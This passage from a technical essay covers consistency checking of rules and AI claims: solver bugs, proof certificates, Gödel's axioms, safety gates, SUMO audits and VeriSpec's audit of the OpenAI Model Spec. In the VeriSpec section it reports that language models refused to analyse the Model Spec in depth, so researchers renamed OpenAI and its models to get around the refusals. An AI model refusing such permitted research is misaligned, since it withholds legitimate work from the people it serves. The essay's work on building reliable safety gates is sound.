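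*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a larger campaign against Z3 and another widely used solver, CVC4. The testers replaced operators in formulas with others of a matching type and compared the solvers' answers. If one solver returns "contradictory" and the other "satisfiable" for the same formula, at least one is wrong. Between September 2019 and September 2020, the testers reported 1,092 bugs of all kinds, not only wrong verdicts. The developers confirmed 819 and had already fixed 685. Before such campaigns, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 from April 2015 to October 2019, and fewer than 50 in CVC4 from July 2010 to October 2019.

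These figures are six years old and describe versions that the developers have since repaired. The testers also designed their formulas to provoke errors, so the counts don't measure how often a solver is wrong about ordinary rules. But they show that a well-regarded solver can contain many undiscovered errors. A wrong "satisfiable" is worse for a safety gate than a wrong "contradictory", which is a false alarm, because the gate would treat a contradictory set as proved consistent.

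Running a second solver is a cheap precaution, though two solvers can make the same mistake.

### Proof certificates

A *proof certificate* is a record of the proof that another program can check. For the core of A, B and C, it could look like this:

1. d (statement A)
2. not-d or a (statement B)
3. not-a (statement C)
4. a (from lines 1 and 2, cancelling d)
5. the empty clause (from lines 3 and 4, cancelling a)

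The checking program confirms that lines 1 to 3 are among the formulas it was given, that each later line follows by one resolution step from the lines it cites, and that the last line is the empty clause. It doesn't have to search, so it can be short enough for a person to review completely. If it accepts the certificate, the alarm is correct even if the solver that found the proof has bugs.

The certificate should start from the formulas the translator wrote. Solvers usually simplify formulas before searching for a proof, and a solver might mistakenly drop a "not" when it does this. A certificate that starts from the simplified formulas could then be valid but prove nothing about the originals.

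Proof assistants offer a similar check. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool sends a problem to outside provers and turns a proof they find into one that Isabelle can check. Sometimes this last step is missing. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, lists five results for which an automated prover had found a proof but the original study contained no checked version. He then proved all five in Lean. So an alarm without a certificate is unconfirmed, but it may well be right.

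### Reading the core against the text

Once the proof has been checked, a person should put the original sentence next to each formula in the core. Three questions cover most of the mistakes that a translation can introduce:

- **Does each formula mean what its sentence means?** The ban on deleting files and the permission to delete temporary files contradicted each other only because the translator had dropped an exception.
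- **Do the same symbols refer to the same things?** If Dana refused on Monday and approved on Tuesday, statements B and C may both be true. The formulas need separate symbols for the two days.
- **Is every added background fact acceptable?** The contradiction about drug molecules in VeriCoT depended on a premise about their weight that the source text didn't contain.

If the person corrects a formula, the whole set has to be tested again. If all the formulas are right, the text itself contains a contradiction, and someone has to decide which sentence to give up, because logic alone doesn't determine that. In the example, withdrawing A removes both cores, but if the agent did delete the backup, A is the one statement that should stay.

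### The contradiction in Gödel's axioms

A correct alarm can take years to explain. This happened with Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, an attempt to prove the existence of God from statements about "positive" properties. Philosophers had discussed the argument since the early 1970s. In 2013, the automated prover Leo-II found that the axioms in Gödel's 1970 manuscript are contradictory.

The contradiction needs only these axioms and definitions:

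- A property and its negation are never both positive.
- If a positive property necessarily entails another property, that one is positive too.
- Necessary existence is a positive property.
- A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily entails every property the thing has.
- A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it.

A property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself, necessarily entails every property, because there can never be a thing that has it but lacks some other property. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, identify this as the lemma from which the contradiction arises.

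If a thing had necessary existence, something would have to be different from itself, so nothing can have necessary existence. But necessary existence is positive, and every positive property can belong to something. If a positive property couldn't belong to anything, it would entail its own negation, and then the property and its negation would both be positive, which the axioms rule out. So it is both possible and impossible for something to have necessary existence.

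The core leaves out Gödel's definition of a Godlike being and every axiom about it, so the likely fault is the definition of essence. The logician Dana Scott had already changed that definition in his version of the argument by adding that a thing must have its essence. Since nothing is different from itself, being different from itself is then no longer an essence of anything. According to *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022), Scott added the clause because he found it natural.

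Nitpick, a program that searches for models, found a simple model of Scott's version but none after the researchers removed his extra clause. This was the first hint of the contradiction. They then tried to derive it, and Leo-II succeeded. Kirchner and colleagues report that Leo-II found the property of being different from oneself by what they call "blind-guessing". Ordinary resolution substitutes terms only to make two literals match, and no pair of literals led to this property.

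People then had to work out what the program had found. Leo-II's inference rules are hard to follow, and other provers supply parts of its proofs. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call understanding and verifying the refutation time-consuming. They had to reconstruct it in Isabelle and published the result in 2016, three years after the discovery. They also improved how Isabelle displays modal formulas so that non-experts could read the proof.

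The mathematician Timothy Chow later called the problem a "minor, fixable bug". Benzmueller (2022) replied in *Odifreddi*, a mailing-list thread, that as far as he knew nobody had noticed it before Leo-II. Both remarks can be true, since one added clause repairs the axioms, but experts overlooked the need for it for about forty years.

In 2026, Benzmüller proved the contradiction again in Lean, which doesn't depend on Isabelle. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, much as a core does, but another proof of the same result might need fewer axioms.

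An auditor of ordinary company rules will rarely meet a proof this difficult. But the case shows why a product should return a short core and a readable derivation along with its alarm, since a team may have only an hour to decide whether to stop an agent.

### Whether the claim or the rules are at fault

When a checker tests an AI model's claim against a set of rules and finds a contradiction, the rules may be inconsistent on their own. To find out, it should test the rules by themselves, the rules with the claim, and the rules with the claim's negation.

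| Rules alone | Rules and claim | Rules and negated claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Contradictory | Contradictory | The rules contradict one another |
| Consistent | Contradictory | Consistent | The claim conflicts with the rules |
| Consistent | Consistent | Contradictory | The claim follows from the rules |
| Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | The rules leave the claim open |

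If the rules had a model, the claim would be either true or false in it, so the model would also satisfy either the rules plus the claim or the rules plus the claim's negation. If both of these sets are contradictory, then the rules have no model.

This is useful even when a checker finds nothing wrong with the rules alone. For example, unit resolution can't derive anything from the four sentences about the agent's log in the discussion of unit resolution: "p or q", "p or not-q", "not-p or q" and "not-p or not-q". Adding the claim p lets it derive q and not-q from the last two sentences, and adding not-p instead lets it derive them from the first two. In both cases it then derives the empty clause and raises an alarm. Together, the two alarms prove that the four sentences are contradictory, which the incomplete checker could not find directly.

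In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to translate a problem into formulas, run Z3, read its output and revise the formulas if necessary. A claim counts as following from the premises only if Z3 finds that the premises are consistent and that adding the negated claim makes them contradictory.

One of their transcripts concerns a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. The trained model, with four billion parameters, used Z3 to check whether a certain person could be huge and whether that person could be not huge. Z3 found a contradiction in both cases. The model then tested the premises alone, found them contradictory too, and correctly answered that the puzzle contradicts itself. Before training, the same model spent ten turns rewriting faulty code and never reached an answer.

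In another transcript, the fault was in background facts that the model had added. The question was whether an animal called Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, but they don't rule out a rabbit being a turtle, so a strict logical test has to allow for it. The trained model added the statement that a rabbit can't be a turtle, then found that both the claim and its negation led to a contradiction. It treated its additions as the likely cause, removed them, and correctly answered "uncertain". The untrained model added similar statements and answered "false" after one test raised an alarm.

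Running only one test can also hide a conflict. In a third puzzle, Tom rents an apartment only if the deposit is below $1,500, but one building requires a deposit of at least one month's rent, which is $2,000. The claim that he will rent there contradicts the premises. The untrained model tested only the negation, that he will not rent there, which is consistent with the premises, and concluded that the answer was uncertain.

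Ganguly and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often the trained models are right. Across 37 benchmarks, training raised the smallest model's share of correct answers from 85.6% to 97.0%. A developer can also have an ordinary program run all three tests every time, instead of letting a language model choose among them.

### Empty approvals

Testing the rules alone for contradictions is even more important when a gate approves any claim that follows from the rules, because contradictory rules prove every claim. An *empty approval* is one that the gate gives only because the rules contradict each other.

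Suppose the rules include the four statements about log files, which imply that the logs both will and will not exist in six months. An AI model claims that it may delete the backups. The program adds the negated claim, "the agent may not delete the backups", finds a contradiction, and approves the claim. But the core contains only the four statements about logs, not the negated claim, so the contradiction has nothing to do with backups.

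The opposite extreme is a core that contains only the negated claim. The claim is then true in every situation, and the rules and facts give it no particular support. VeriCoT's formula about the mouse was such a claim. An auditor could have seen from the core that the proof didn't use the source text.

Ganguly and colleagues filter out some empty formulas during training. For example, their program rejects code that declares no symbols and makes fewer than two assertions, or that asserts only trivial formulas such as "true". It also measures how many words from the problem appear in the code. These checks are based on the code's text, so a long formula that is true in every situation can pass them. A core shows which statements a proof actually used.

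Still, a core that looks normal doesn't prove that the rules are consistent. Suppose the rules contain both p and not-p, and the AI model claims p. The program adds the negated claim, not-p, and may return a core made up of the rule p and the negated claim. The approval then seems to rest on p, although the rules support not-p just as strongly. To rule this out, the program has to show that all the rules can be true together. Searching for a contradiction and finding none isn't enough, because the search may have missed one.

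### Searching for a model

To help tell whether silence means consistency, a checker can search for a model of the set while it searches for a contradiction. If it finds a model, the set is consistent.

A common method is to try situations with one object, then two, then three, and so on. For each size, the program writes out what the rules require of every object and looks for a combination of truth values that meets all the requirements. Under the earlier rules, every agent reports to its supervisor and no agent reports to itself. With a single agent, that agent would have to be its own supervisor and report to itself, which the second rule forbids. With two agents, each can supervise the other, so the program has found a model and can stop.

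A separate program can check the model by evaluating every rule in it. This protects against errors in the solver, just as a certificate does for an alarm. The checker then has three possible verdicts:

| Result of the two searches | Verdict | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A derivation of the empty clause | Contradictory | Check every step of the proof |
| A model | Consistent | Evaluate every statement in the model |
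| Neither | Undecided | There is nothing to check |

If the program finds both a proof and a model for the same formulas, it contains an error.

People should also read the model, because it can expose a bad translation that the verdict "consistent" alone would not show. For example, a reader who finds a nine-year-old adult in the model would see that the formulas lack a rule about the age of adults.

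The study of Gödel's argument that Benzmüller carried over to Lean uses the same three verdicts. His benchmark contains 294 statements that follow from their assumptions. For another 35, the original study gives a situation in which the assumptions are true and the statement is false. It left ten more open because of the methods available at the time, and a later article settled all of them.

The same benchmark shows that silence within a time limit can mean little. Benzmüller ran six provers on the 294 statements that are known to follow. Together, they proved 227 within ten seconds and 232 within sixty, leaving 62 that no prover could prove at the longer limit. None of them proved any of the other 45 statements, as expected of sound provers. The settings mattered far more than the time limit. The prover Zipperposition proved 101 statements in a single mode and 213 with a set of strategies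 that its developers recommend. These statements are unusually hard for a solver because they involve properties of properties, but a buyer should still ask which settings a product uses.

A solver can also return no verdict because its input is faulty. For the smallest model Ganguly and colleagues trained, 41.3% of Z3 calls ended in an error before training and 19.0% after. Ganguly and colleagues count errors and timeouts as unresolved, but a product that checks only whether the solver returned "contradictory" would treat them as silence.

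### When the search stops by itself

A search for a contradiction sometimes stops because there is nothing new to derive. If the method is refutation-complete, this proves that the set is consistent, because the method would have derived the empty clause from a contradictory set.

With an incomplete method, a search that stops without finding a contradiction does not prove consistency. Resolution without factoring, for example, stops this way on the two contradictory rules about logged requests, and a program that then prints "consistent" is wrong. This mistake is easy to make because a developer might write the program for a complete method, where the verdict is justified, and later switch on a restriction that makes the method incomplete. The program should therefore track its settings. If any setting or missing inference rule could have prevented it from finding a contradiction, it should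 report "undecided" when the search stops, unless it has also found a model.

### Rules that only an infinite situation can satisfy

A set can be consistent without having any finite model. In that case, a search through ever larger finite situations never succeeds. The standard example is an endless strict ordering, such as these three rules for a log:

- No event is later than itself.
- If one event is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third.
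- For every event, there is a later one.

Suppose the log contains only three events. Someone who starts at any event and keeps moving to a later one must, within three moves, return to an event they have already visited. By the rule about chains of events, that event is later than itself, which the rules forbid. The same argument works for any finite number of events.

The rules are still consistent, because the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfy them if we treat the numbers as events and read "later" as "greater". No number is greater than itself, the rule about chains holds, and every number has a greater one.

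The search for a contradiction can't give an answer either, because resolution keeps deriving facts about later and later events. Both searches can run forever on three rules that a person can easily understand, so the checker can only report "undecided".

A person can help by proposing the infinite model. If the translator replaces "later" with "greater" and "the next event" with "x + 1", an SMT solver can check each rule as a statement about whole numbers. For example, it checks the third rule by looking for a number x that is not smaller than x + 1. It shows that none exists, so the rule holds for every number. If all three rules pass, the whole numbers are a model and the rules are consistent.

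Another option is to check whether the rule matches what its author meant. A real log ends, so "every event except the last has a later one" is probably closer to the intention. With that change, a log with a single event is a model.

No program can confirm every consistent set in this way. If one could, running it alongside a complete search for contradictions would decide every case in first-order logic, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

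## Finding conflicts inside a large set of rules

A model proves that a set of rules is consistent, but not that an agent can always obey them, because few of the rules may apply in the situation the model describes. To find the remaining conflicts, an auditor has to test the rules in situations where they do apply, and a large rule set has too many such situations to test.

### Conflicts that need a particular case

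Suppose a delivery company has the rules "Fragile parcels must go by air" and "Parcels with batteries must not go by air." As clauses, they are:

- not Fragile(x) or Air(x)
- not Battery(x) or not Air(x)

The clauses are consistent, because there may be no fragile parcel with a battery. But when a customer hands in such a parcel, the company can't follow both rules.

The remedy is to add the conditions of both rules as facts and test again. The program makes up a new parcel, c, and adds Fragile(c) and Battery(c). As with the temporary file called "cache", the set is now contradictory, because one rule gives Air(c) and the other "not Air(c)". (These clauses drop the "must", so nobody should mix them with a log of actual shipments.)

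Some rules have conditions that can never hold together. For example, "Parcels under 2 kg must go by post" and "Parcels over 30 kg must not go by post" never apply to the same parcel, but assuming both conditions produces a contradiction. The program should therefore first test only the conditions and any background facts, and skip the pair if these are already contradictory.

A program can also look for such conflicts without making up parcels. Cancelling Air(x) between the company's two rules gives "not Fragile(x) or not Battery(x)", which means no fragile parcel has a battery. A shipping rule can't make that true, so a derived clause that mentions conditions but no actions points to a conflict unless the background facts already imply it. For clauses without variables, a program can find all these conflicts by resolving on each action in turn and then dropping the clauses that mention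 it. The clauses left at the end are true in exactly those situations where someone can obey all the rules. The number of clauses can grow very quickly, so this works best when the rules mention few actions.

If the company ranks the battery rule above the rule for fragile parcels, the parcel goes by road and there is no conflict. As with the ban on deleting files, the translator has to write this priority into the rule as an exception: "not Fragile(x) or Battery(x) or Air(x)". *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo, 2025) uses "irresolvable" only for conflicts between norms with no clear priority among them. Buyers should ask which kind of conflict a product detects, because *When Logic Meets Language* (Petersen and Schoop, 2026) found that different disciplines test for different things when they check a contract's consistency.

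### Pairs, trios and larger groups

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from the OpenAI Model Spec. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 405 rules form 81,810 pairs. At the speeds measured on the small clinical rule sets, Z3 could test every pair in about four minutes, while GPT-5.5 would need more than five days judging one pair at a time.

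Pair tests miss some conflicts, however. The clauses "p or q", "not-p" and "not-q" are contradictory together, but any two of them have a model. The delivery company would have the same problem with these rules:

- Urgent parcels must go by air or by courier.
- Parcels with batteries must not go by air.
- Parcels for the islands must not go by courier.

An urgent parcel with a battery can go by courier, and an urgent parcel for the islands can go by air. A non-urgent parcel with a battery can go to the islands by post. Every pair therefore passes, but nobody can legally ship an urgent parcel with a battery to the islands.

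Testing larger groups soon becomes impractical:

| Rules tested together | Groups among 405 rules | Time at 3 milliseconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81,810 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 10,989,810 | 9 hours |
| 4 | 1,104,475,905 | 38 days |

Some conflicts involve many more rules than that. In the earlier case of eleven agents and ten sandboxes, suppose each of the 55 pairs of agents has its own rule against sharing a sandbox. An operator can obey any 54 of these rules by letting the remaining pair share, but can't obey all 55. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves by a similar argument that for any N of at least 3, there is a contradictory set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent.

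One improvement is to add the conditions of two rules as before but test them against the whole rule set. This takes the same number of tests, though each is larger. It also catches conflicts among three rules when the third, like "No parcel may go by courier," applies to every parcel. It still misses the conflict about the islands, because no test adds all three conditions.

### Selecting statements around a symbol

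People who maintain large knowledge bases had to look for conflicts in them long before anyone wrote rules for language models. One such knowledge base, SUMO (the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology), defines everyday concepts in formal logic. An earlier method of checking started with an empty set and added one statement at a time, using a theorem prover to test for a contradiction after each. It became unreliable once the set was so complex that the prover often ran out of time.

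Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, instead test many small subsets, each built around one symbol:

1. The program picks a *seed symbol*, for example "Battery".
2. It takes the statements that contain the symbol, or only the longest or most varied of them.
3. It adds statements that define the other symbols in the subset. It treats a statement as a definition of its rarest symbol, because people tend to explain rare terms by common ones. A statement that lithium batteries are dangerous goods would thus count as defining "lithium battery". The program repeats this step until it has followed up every symbol or reached a size limit.
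4. A prover searches the subset for a contradiction for between 3 and 30 seconds.

A contradiction in any subset is also a contradiction in the whole knowledge base, so the method raises no false alarms about the formulas. It misses a contradiction if the statements that produce it never end up in the same subset or if the prover runs out of time.

Schulz and colleagues first tried this on a 2010 version of SUMO with 55,588 formulas. They picked 600 random seed symbols, 600 of the rarest and 600 of the most frequent. The program used these to build 48,600 subsets of the formulas, and the prover E spent up to three seconds on each. E found 653 subsets contradictory and 6,566 consistent, and it ran out of time on the other 41,381, or 85%. The timeouts alone would have taken about 34 hours of processor time.

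The most frequent symbols led to 623 of the 653 contradictory subsets, probably because their subsets were smaller, so the prover could finish more of them. All the contradictions involved the same faulty statement, a definition of the union of two classes that used the relation "instance" where it needed "member". With that statement removed, the search found no more contradictions.

The method found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc, another knowledge base of everyday facts. One contradiction had a core of seven statements, two of which confused periods of time with geographical regions. The other had a core of twenty, and its cause was less obvious.

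The third test used 146,700 formulas from the Mizar library of formal mathematics. The program took 15 hours to build 286,614 subsets, and E then ran for 18 hours on 50 processors without finding a contradiction. Schulz and colleagues had expected this, because in earlier experiments hundreds of combinations of provers and selection methods had run on the library for weeks without finding one.

They therefore damaged over 6,000 of the library's statements on purpose by removing the assumption that some object is not empty. One damaged statement implied that every natural number is non-empty, which is false for zero, because set theory represents zero as the empty set. E searched 3,600 subsets for up to 30 seconds each and found 2,312 of them contradictory, but only eight damaged statements caused these contradictions. A program corrected those eight and started E again.

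In the first seven rounds, the prover E found 52 damaged statements. It found nothing in the next three, one more in the eleventh after searching for 29.5 seconds, and nothing in the last four. Together, the 15 rounds took about 400 hours of processor time. Another prover, Vampire, then found 29 more in the same subsets.

After the repairs, 3,188 different damaged statements remained in the subsets. Some of these may cause no contradiction, because a statement can still be true, or at least consistent with the others, without the assumption it lost. But Vampire could still find contradictions after E had stopped finding any within the same time limit, so an auditor should try a second prover before relying on one prover's failure to find a contradiction.

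### Keeping SUMO free of contradictions

SUMO has since grown to about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements. *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* (Pease and Schulz, 2022) describes how SUMO's developers look for contradictions. They can't prove that SUMO is consistent, because it is far too large for programs that search for models. They typically find a few contradictions a year, many through long chains of reasoning that only newer provers can complete.

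In one test, a program translated SUMO into 2,094,675 formulas, many more than people had written, and built 45,387 subsets in a few hours. Vampire then took over a day to search the subsets and found a contradiction in one, with a 120-step proof.

The fault was a rule that everything located in an airstream is a gas. In outline, the proof places the United Nations in an airstream, because SUMO classes it as a physical thing, and the rule then makes it a gas. But SUMO also classes the United Nations as a collection, and a collection can't be a gas. The developers repaired the rule by changing "located in" to "part of", since a bird, for example, can be located in an airstream without being part of it.

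This contradiction also needed a particular case, because the faulty rule could cause a contradiction only if something implied that an airstream exists. The only statement that implied this was in SUMO's geography file, which lists cyclones as a hazard in the Southern Ocean. An auditor who adds a sample object of each kind as a fact, as with parcel c, doesn't need to rely on an unrelated file to supply one.

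Pease and Schulz point out that people used SUMO productively while it contained undiscovered contradictions. In their view, a proof that uses the question asked is valid for the statements it relies on, whatever is wrong elsewhere. This is reasonable for a program that answers questions, but it gives little assurance to someone who needs every answer to be right. The rule about airstreams could have led to a normal-looking proof that a bird is a gas.

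The developers run quick checks before they start a prover. Their text editor flags misspelled symbols, relations with the wrong number of arguments, and objects assigned to two classes that should have no members in common. They also keep about 50 test questions with known answers. These tests have exposed contradictions and also show when a repair has removed a statement from SUMO that is needed to answer a question.

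Later work has extended the search to statements that first-order logic can't express directly. SUMO contains relations that take any number of arguments. Earlier translations covered these relations only up to a fixed number of arguments, so a contradiction that needed more would have gone unnoticed. *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (Brown, Pease and Urban, 2023) removed that limit. Its translation still omits statements about time, necessity, obligation and permission, so it wouldn't help an auditor check rules about duties.

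In *Formalizing Natural Language*, Thompson, Pease and colleagues (2025) apply the method to policy documents. A language model trained on about 12 million artificial sentences translates a document into logic, their program adds the translation to SUMO, and Vampire searches for contradictions. The paper gives no figures for how many it finds. SUMO's *What's New* page lists a prover designed specifically for SUMO, released in July 2026.

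### VeriSpec, an audit in ordinary language

Xie and colleagues keep the rules in English instead of translating them into logic. Like Wang and colleagues, they worry that formal logic blurs the differences between duties and permissions. Their program, VeriSpec, uses a language model as the verifier. This approach preserves more of the text's meaning but gives up the guarantee against false alarms, because a language model can accept a bad argument.

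VeriSpec gives each rule a condition, a required behaviour and one of five authority levels. It also attaches the examples, definitions and exceptions needed to interpret the rule. Language models then sort the 405 rules into 45 topics. The program groups rules that share a topic and authority level, then merges small groups, which leaves 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. It doesn't compare rules at different levels, because the Model Spec already gives priority to the higher-level rule.

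The verifier, Claude Opus 5, can report a conflict between two rules only if it describes a concrete situation in which both apply, explains why no response could satisfy both, and shows that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. The researchers ran it five times on every group. They first replaced the names of OpenAI and its models, because language models often refused to analyse the original document in depth.

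VeriSpec reported 13 possible conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. Xie and colleagues also tried simpler methods with the same language model:

| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Cost of the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent reads the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Text of each section, with burden of proof | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
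| Extracted rules of each section, with burden of proof | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, without burden of proof | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

Grouping by topic brought together rules from distant sections, and the burden of proof reduced the number of reports from 221 to 13. The costs don't include the reviewers' time. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each report, 13 reports would take a little over three hours and 221 would take about 55 hours.

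In one confirmed conflict, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" with nothing else in the output, because another program will read it. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment in such cases, and another requires it to point out false premises. This conflict has the same form as the one about fragile parcels with batteries.

Other confirmed conflicts are open to dispute. In one, a mother describes putting her child at risk and asks the assistant to say she isn't a bad mother. According to Xie and colleagues, one rule permits a polite reassurance and another forbids it as flattery. But an assistant that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, because the first doesn't require it. In another, a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. Correcting the error would change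 something the user didn't ask to change, while leaving it would go against the rule that code should "typically" run. But the word "typically" allows for exceptions.

Xie and colleagues reported all five conflicts to the developers of the Model Spec, who responded positively and began discussing them internally. That is encouraging, though it doesn't mean OpenAI agreed that all five were conflicts.

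### What VeriSpec can miss

Nobody knows how many conflicts VeriSpec missed, since there is no complete list of the conflicts in the Model Spec. Some could be between rules that the verifier never checked together. Of the 81,810 pairs, 27,589 consist of two rules at the same authority level. A group of 26 rules contains 325 pairs, so 32 groups can contain at most 10,400. The verifier therefore never checked the two rules together in at least 62% of the same-level pairs. Most of these rules probably have little to do with each other, but the grouping depends on a language model's judgment of which rules are related.

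The definition of a conflict also covers only two rules at a time. The verifier checks a whole group and might detect a conflict among three rules, but it can report only two of them. Pairs of rules at different levels can also matter, because a higher rule may completely cancel a lower one without the author noticing, as the ban on deleting files did to the permission for temporary files in Cedar.

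Xie and colleagues write that the number of different candidates had levelled off by the fifth run. The search may still have missed conflicts, because all five runs used the same language model, instructions and groups. A conflict between rules in different groups would go unnoticed however often the program ran. The verifier may also misread a rule the same way every time.

### Choosing between a prover and a language model

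Xie and colleagues didn't compare VeriSpec with a prover, and SUMO is a very different text from the Model Spec. Still, the two kinds of audit have different strengths:

| | Prover on subsets of SUMO | VeriSpec on the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | None about the formulas, unless the prover has a bug | 8 of 13 reports |
| **Sources of misses** | Statements in separate subsets, timeouts, meaning lost in translation | Rules in separate groups or at different levels, trios, errors of the language model |
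| **Preparation** | About 80,000 statements written by hand in formal logic | 405 rules extracted with the help of a language model |
| **Cost of a search** | A few hours to build the subsets and over a day of proving | $55.62 |
| **Reviewer's task** | Follow a long proof and find the faulty statement | Judge whether the situation and the argument are convincing |

A company without a formal version of its rules can start by using a language model to get a short list of possible conflicts within days. It could then translate only the rules on that list into logic and have a solver check them. Thirteen small translations are much less work than 405, and an expert can review each one.

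The solver would confirm the conflict about Canberra once someone added both conditions as facts. In the parent case, the translator would have to decide what "may" means. If "may" permits the assistant to reassure the parent but doesn't require it, the solver finds a response that breaks no rule. This second step reduces false alarms, but it can't recover a conflict that the language model never reported.

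If the rules are already written in a formal language, an auditor should start with the solver. Testing every pair of rules takes little compute, and the results don't depend on how a language model groups the rules. A language model can still help by suggesting realistic situations for the solver to test, especially ones that combine three or more conditions.

### Repairing a set of claims

Once an auditor has found the conflicts, someone has to resolve them. QXR, a program by He and colleagues, is meant to resolve conflicts between claims in ordinary language, such as passages that a search system retrieves from many documents. It tries to remove as few claims as possible, using a language model to judge whether a set of claims is consistent.

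If the judge finds a contradiction, QXR splits the set in half. If one half is contradictory by itself, QXR continues searching there. If neither is, the conflict must involve claims from both, so QXR shrinks one half while keeping the other fixed, and then shrinks the other. If the judge never erred, QXR would need a few dozen calls to find a conflict between two claims among 1,000, compared with 1,000 calls for leaving out one claim at a time. QXR then deletes a small number of claims, enough to break every conflict it has found, and repeats the process until the judge finds no contradiction.

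He and colleagues compared this with asking the language model once for the largest consistent subset. They built sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 61.7% of the valid claims when asked once and 95.7% with QXR. In both cases, at least 97% of the claims it kept were valid. On FEVER, the results were closer, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept slightly more of the valid claims when asked once (98.4%) than with QXR (95.8%).

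The results were also mixed on RAMDocs, a set of questions with conflicting search results. With QXR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 85.4% of the valid claims, up from 81.4%. But the share of kept claims that it should have removed rose from 3.8% to 11.3%, which probably outweighs that gain for a safety check.

These experiments provide little evidence about conflicts among three statements, although one of the main arguments for QXR is that it can find conflicts that pair tests can't. The conflicts that He and colleagues planted in the VitaminC sets are all pairs. QXR also stops when its judge finds no contradiction, even if the judge is wrong.

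Deleting as little as possible is riskier for rules than for claims. Removing either of the delivery company's original two rules resolves the conflict, but removing the one about batteries could put a plane at risk. He and colleagues suggest giving claims different weights, so that the program tends to delete the less important ones. A company would often do better to keep both rules and add an exception, such as "Fragile parcels must go by air unless they contain a battery." It then has to test the whole set again, as after any repair. If the set also includes "Fragile parcels must not go by road," a fragile parcel with a battery may have no permitted route.

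## Measuring how many contradictions are missed

Reviewers can check a program's alarms by hand, as Xie and colleagues did with VeriSpec's reports, but they can't learn from this how many contradictions the program missed. To measure that, testers need sets of statements that are certain to be contradictory, which they usually make by planting contradictions. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of contradictory sets on which the program raises an alarm. The remaining sets are misses, including those on which the program ran out of time.

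### Planting contradictions

A tester can build contradictory sets in several ways:

- **Negate a consequence.** "Every file in the archive is encrypted" and "The report is in the archive" imply that the report is encrypted. The tester adds "The report is not encrypted".
- **Merge exclusive conditions.** Under the rules "No trainee holds a master key" and "Every shift leader holds a master key", nobody can be both a trainee and a shift leader. The tester adds that Lee is both.
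- **Hide the clash behind a chain.** The tester states A, then "if A, then B", "if B, then C" and so on for n links, and finally denies the last statement in the chain.

Each contradictory set needs a consistent twin that looks almost the same. In the archive example, the twin contains "The memo is not encrypted", which is consistent because nothing places the memo in the archive. In the twin of the keys example, Lee is a trainee and Dana is a shift leader. For the chain, the tester reverses one link, so that "if B, then C" becomes "if C, then B". The result is consistent because A and B can be true while everything after them is false.

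Without consistent twins in the test, a program that raised an alarm on everything would get a perfect score. If a supposedly sound checker raises an alarm on a twin, either the program has a bug or the translation is wrong. Testers make mistakes too, so a solver should confirm each contradictory set with a proof and each twin with a model that satisfies it.

A tester should also ask directly whether the statements can all be true. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen language models a five-step chain together with a sentence denying one of the statements in the middle. They asked whether the last statement was true and accepted only the answer "Indeterminate". Models without special training in reasoning scored almost zero, although most of the models could follow consistent chains of up to 128 steps. But the researchers didn't tell the models what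 to answer if the statements conflicted, and "True" is defensible because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

### Varying one thing at a time

If a program misses a contradiction that involves equations, a long proof, hundreds of irrelevant statements and awkward sentences, the tester can't tell which of these caused the miss. The tester should change one of them while keeping the others fixed. *QMFOL* (2026) does something similar with 2,880 logic problems, 36 for each combination of four depths of reasoning, four widths and five numbers of irrelevant statements.

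To confirm that a contradiction needs a particular inference rule, the tester can run a prover that has every other rule. If the set of statements is small enough for the search to finish, and the prover raises no alarm, the contradiction needs that rule.

A tester who plants a five-step proof may accidentally create a shorter one. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, examined FLD×2, a set of computer-generated logic problems. In a sample of problems labelled as five steps deep, the smallest proof averaged 3.1 steps, and an average of only 2.1 steps were unavoidable, meaning that they occurred in every possible proof. Part of the difference arises because FLD×2 counts replacing a variable with a name as a step. Another set, ProofWriter, averaged 4.7 unavoidable steps at depth five. Juran and colleagues also prove that giving a prover more rules can make a step avoidable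 but never unavoidable. The tester should therefore record the length of the shortest proof that uses the checker's own rules, not the length of the planted proof.

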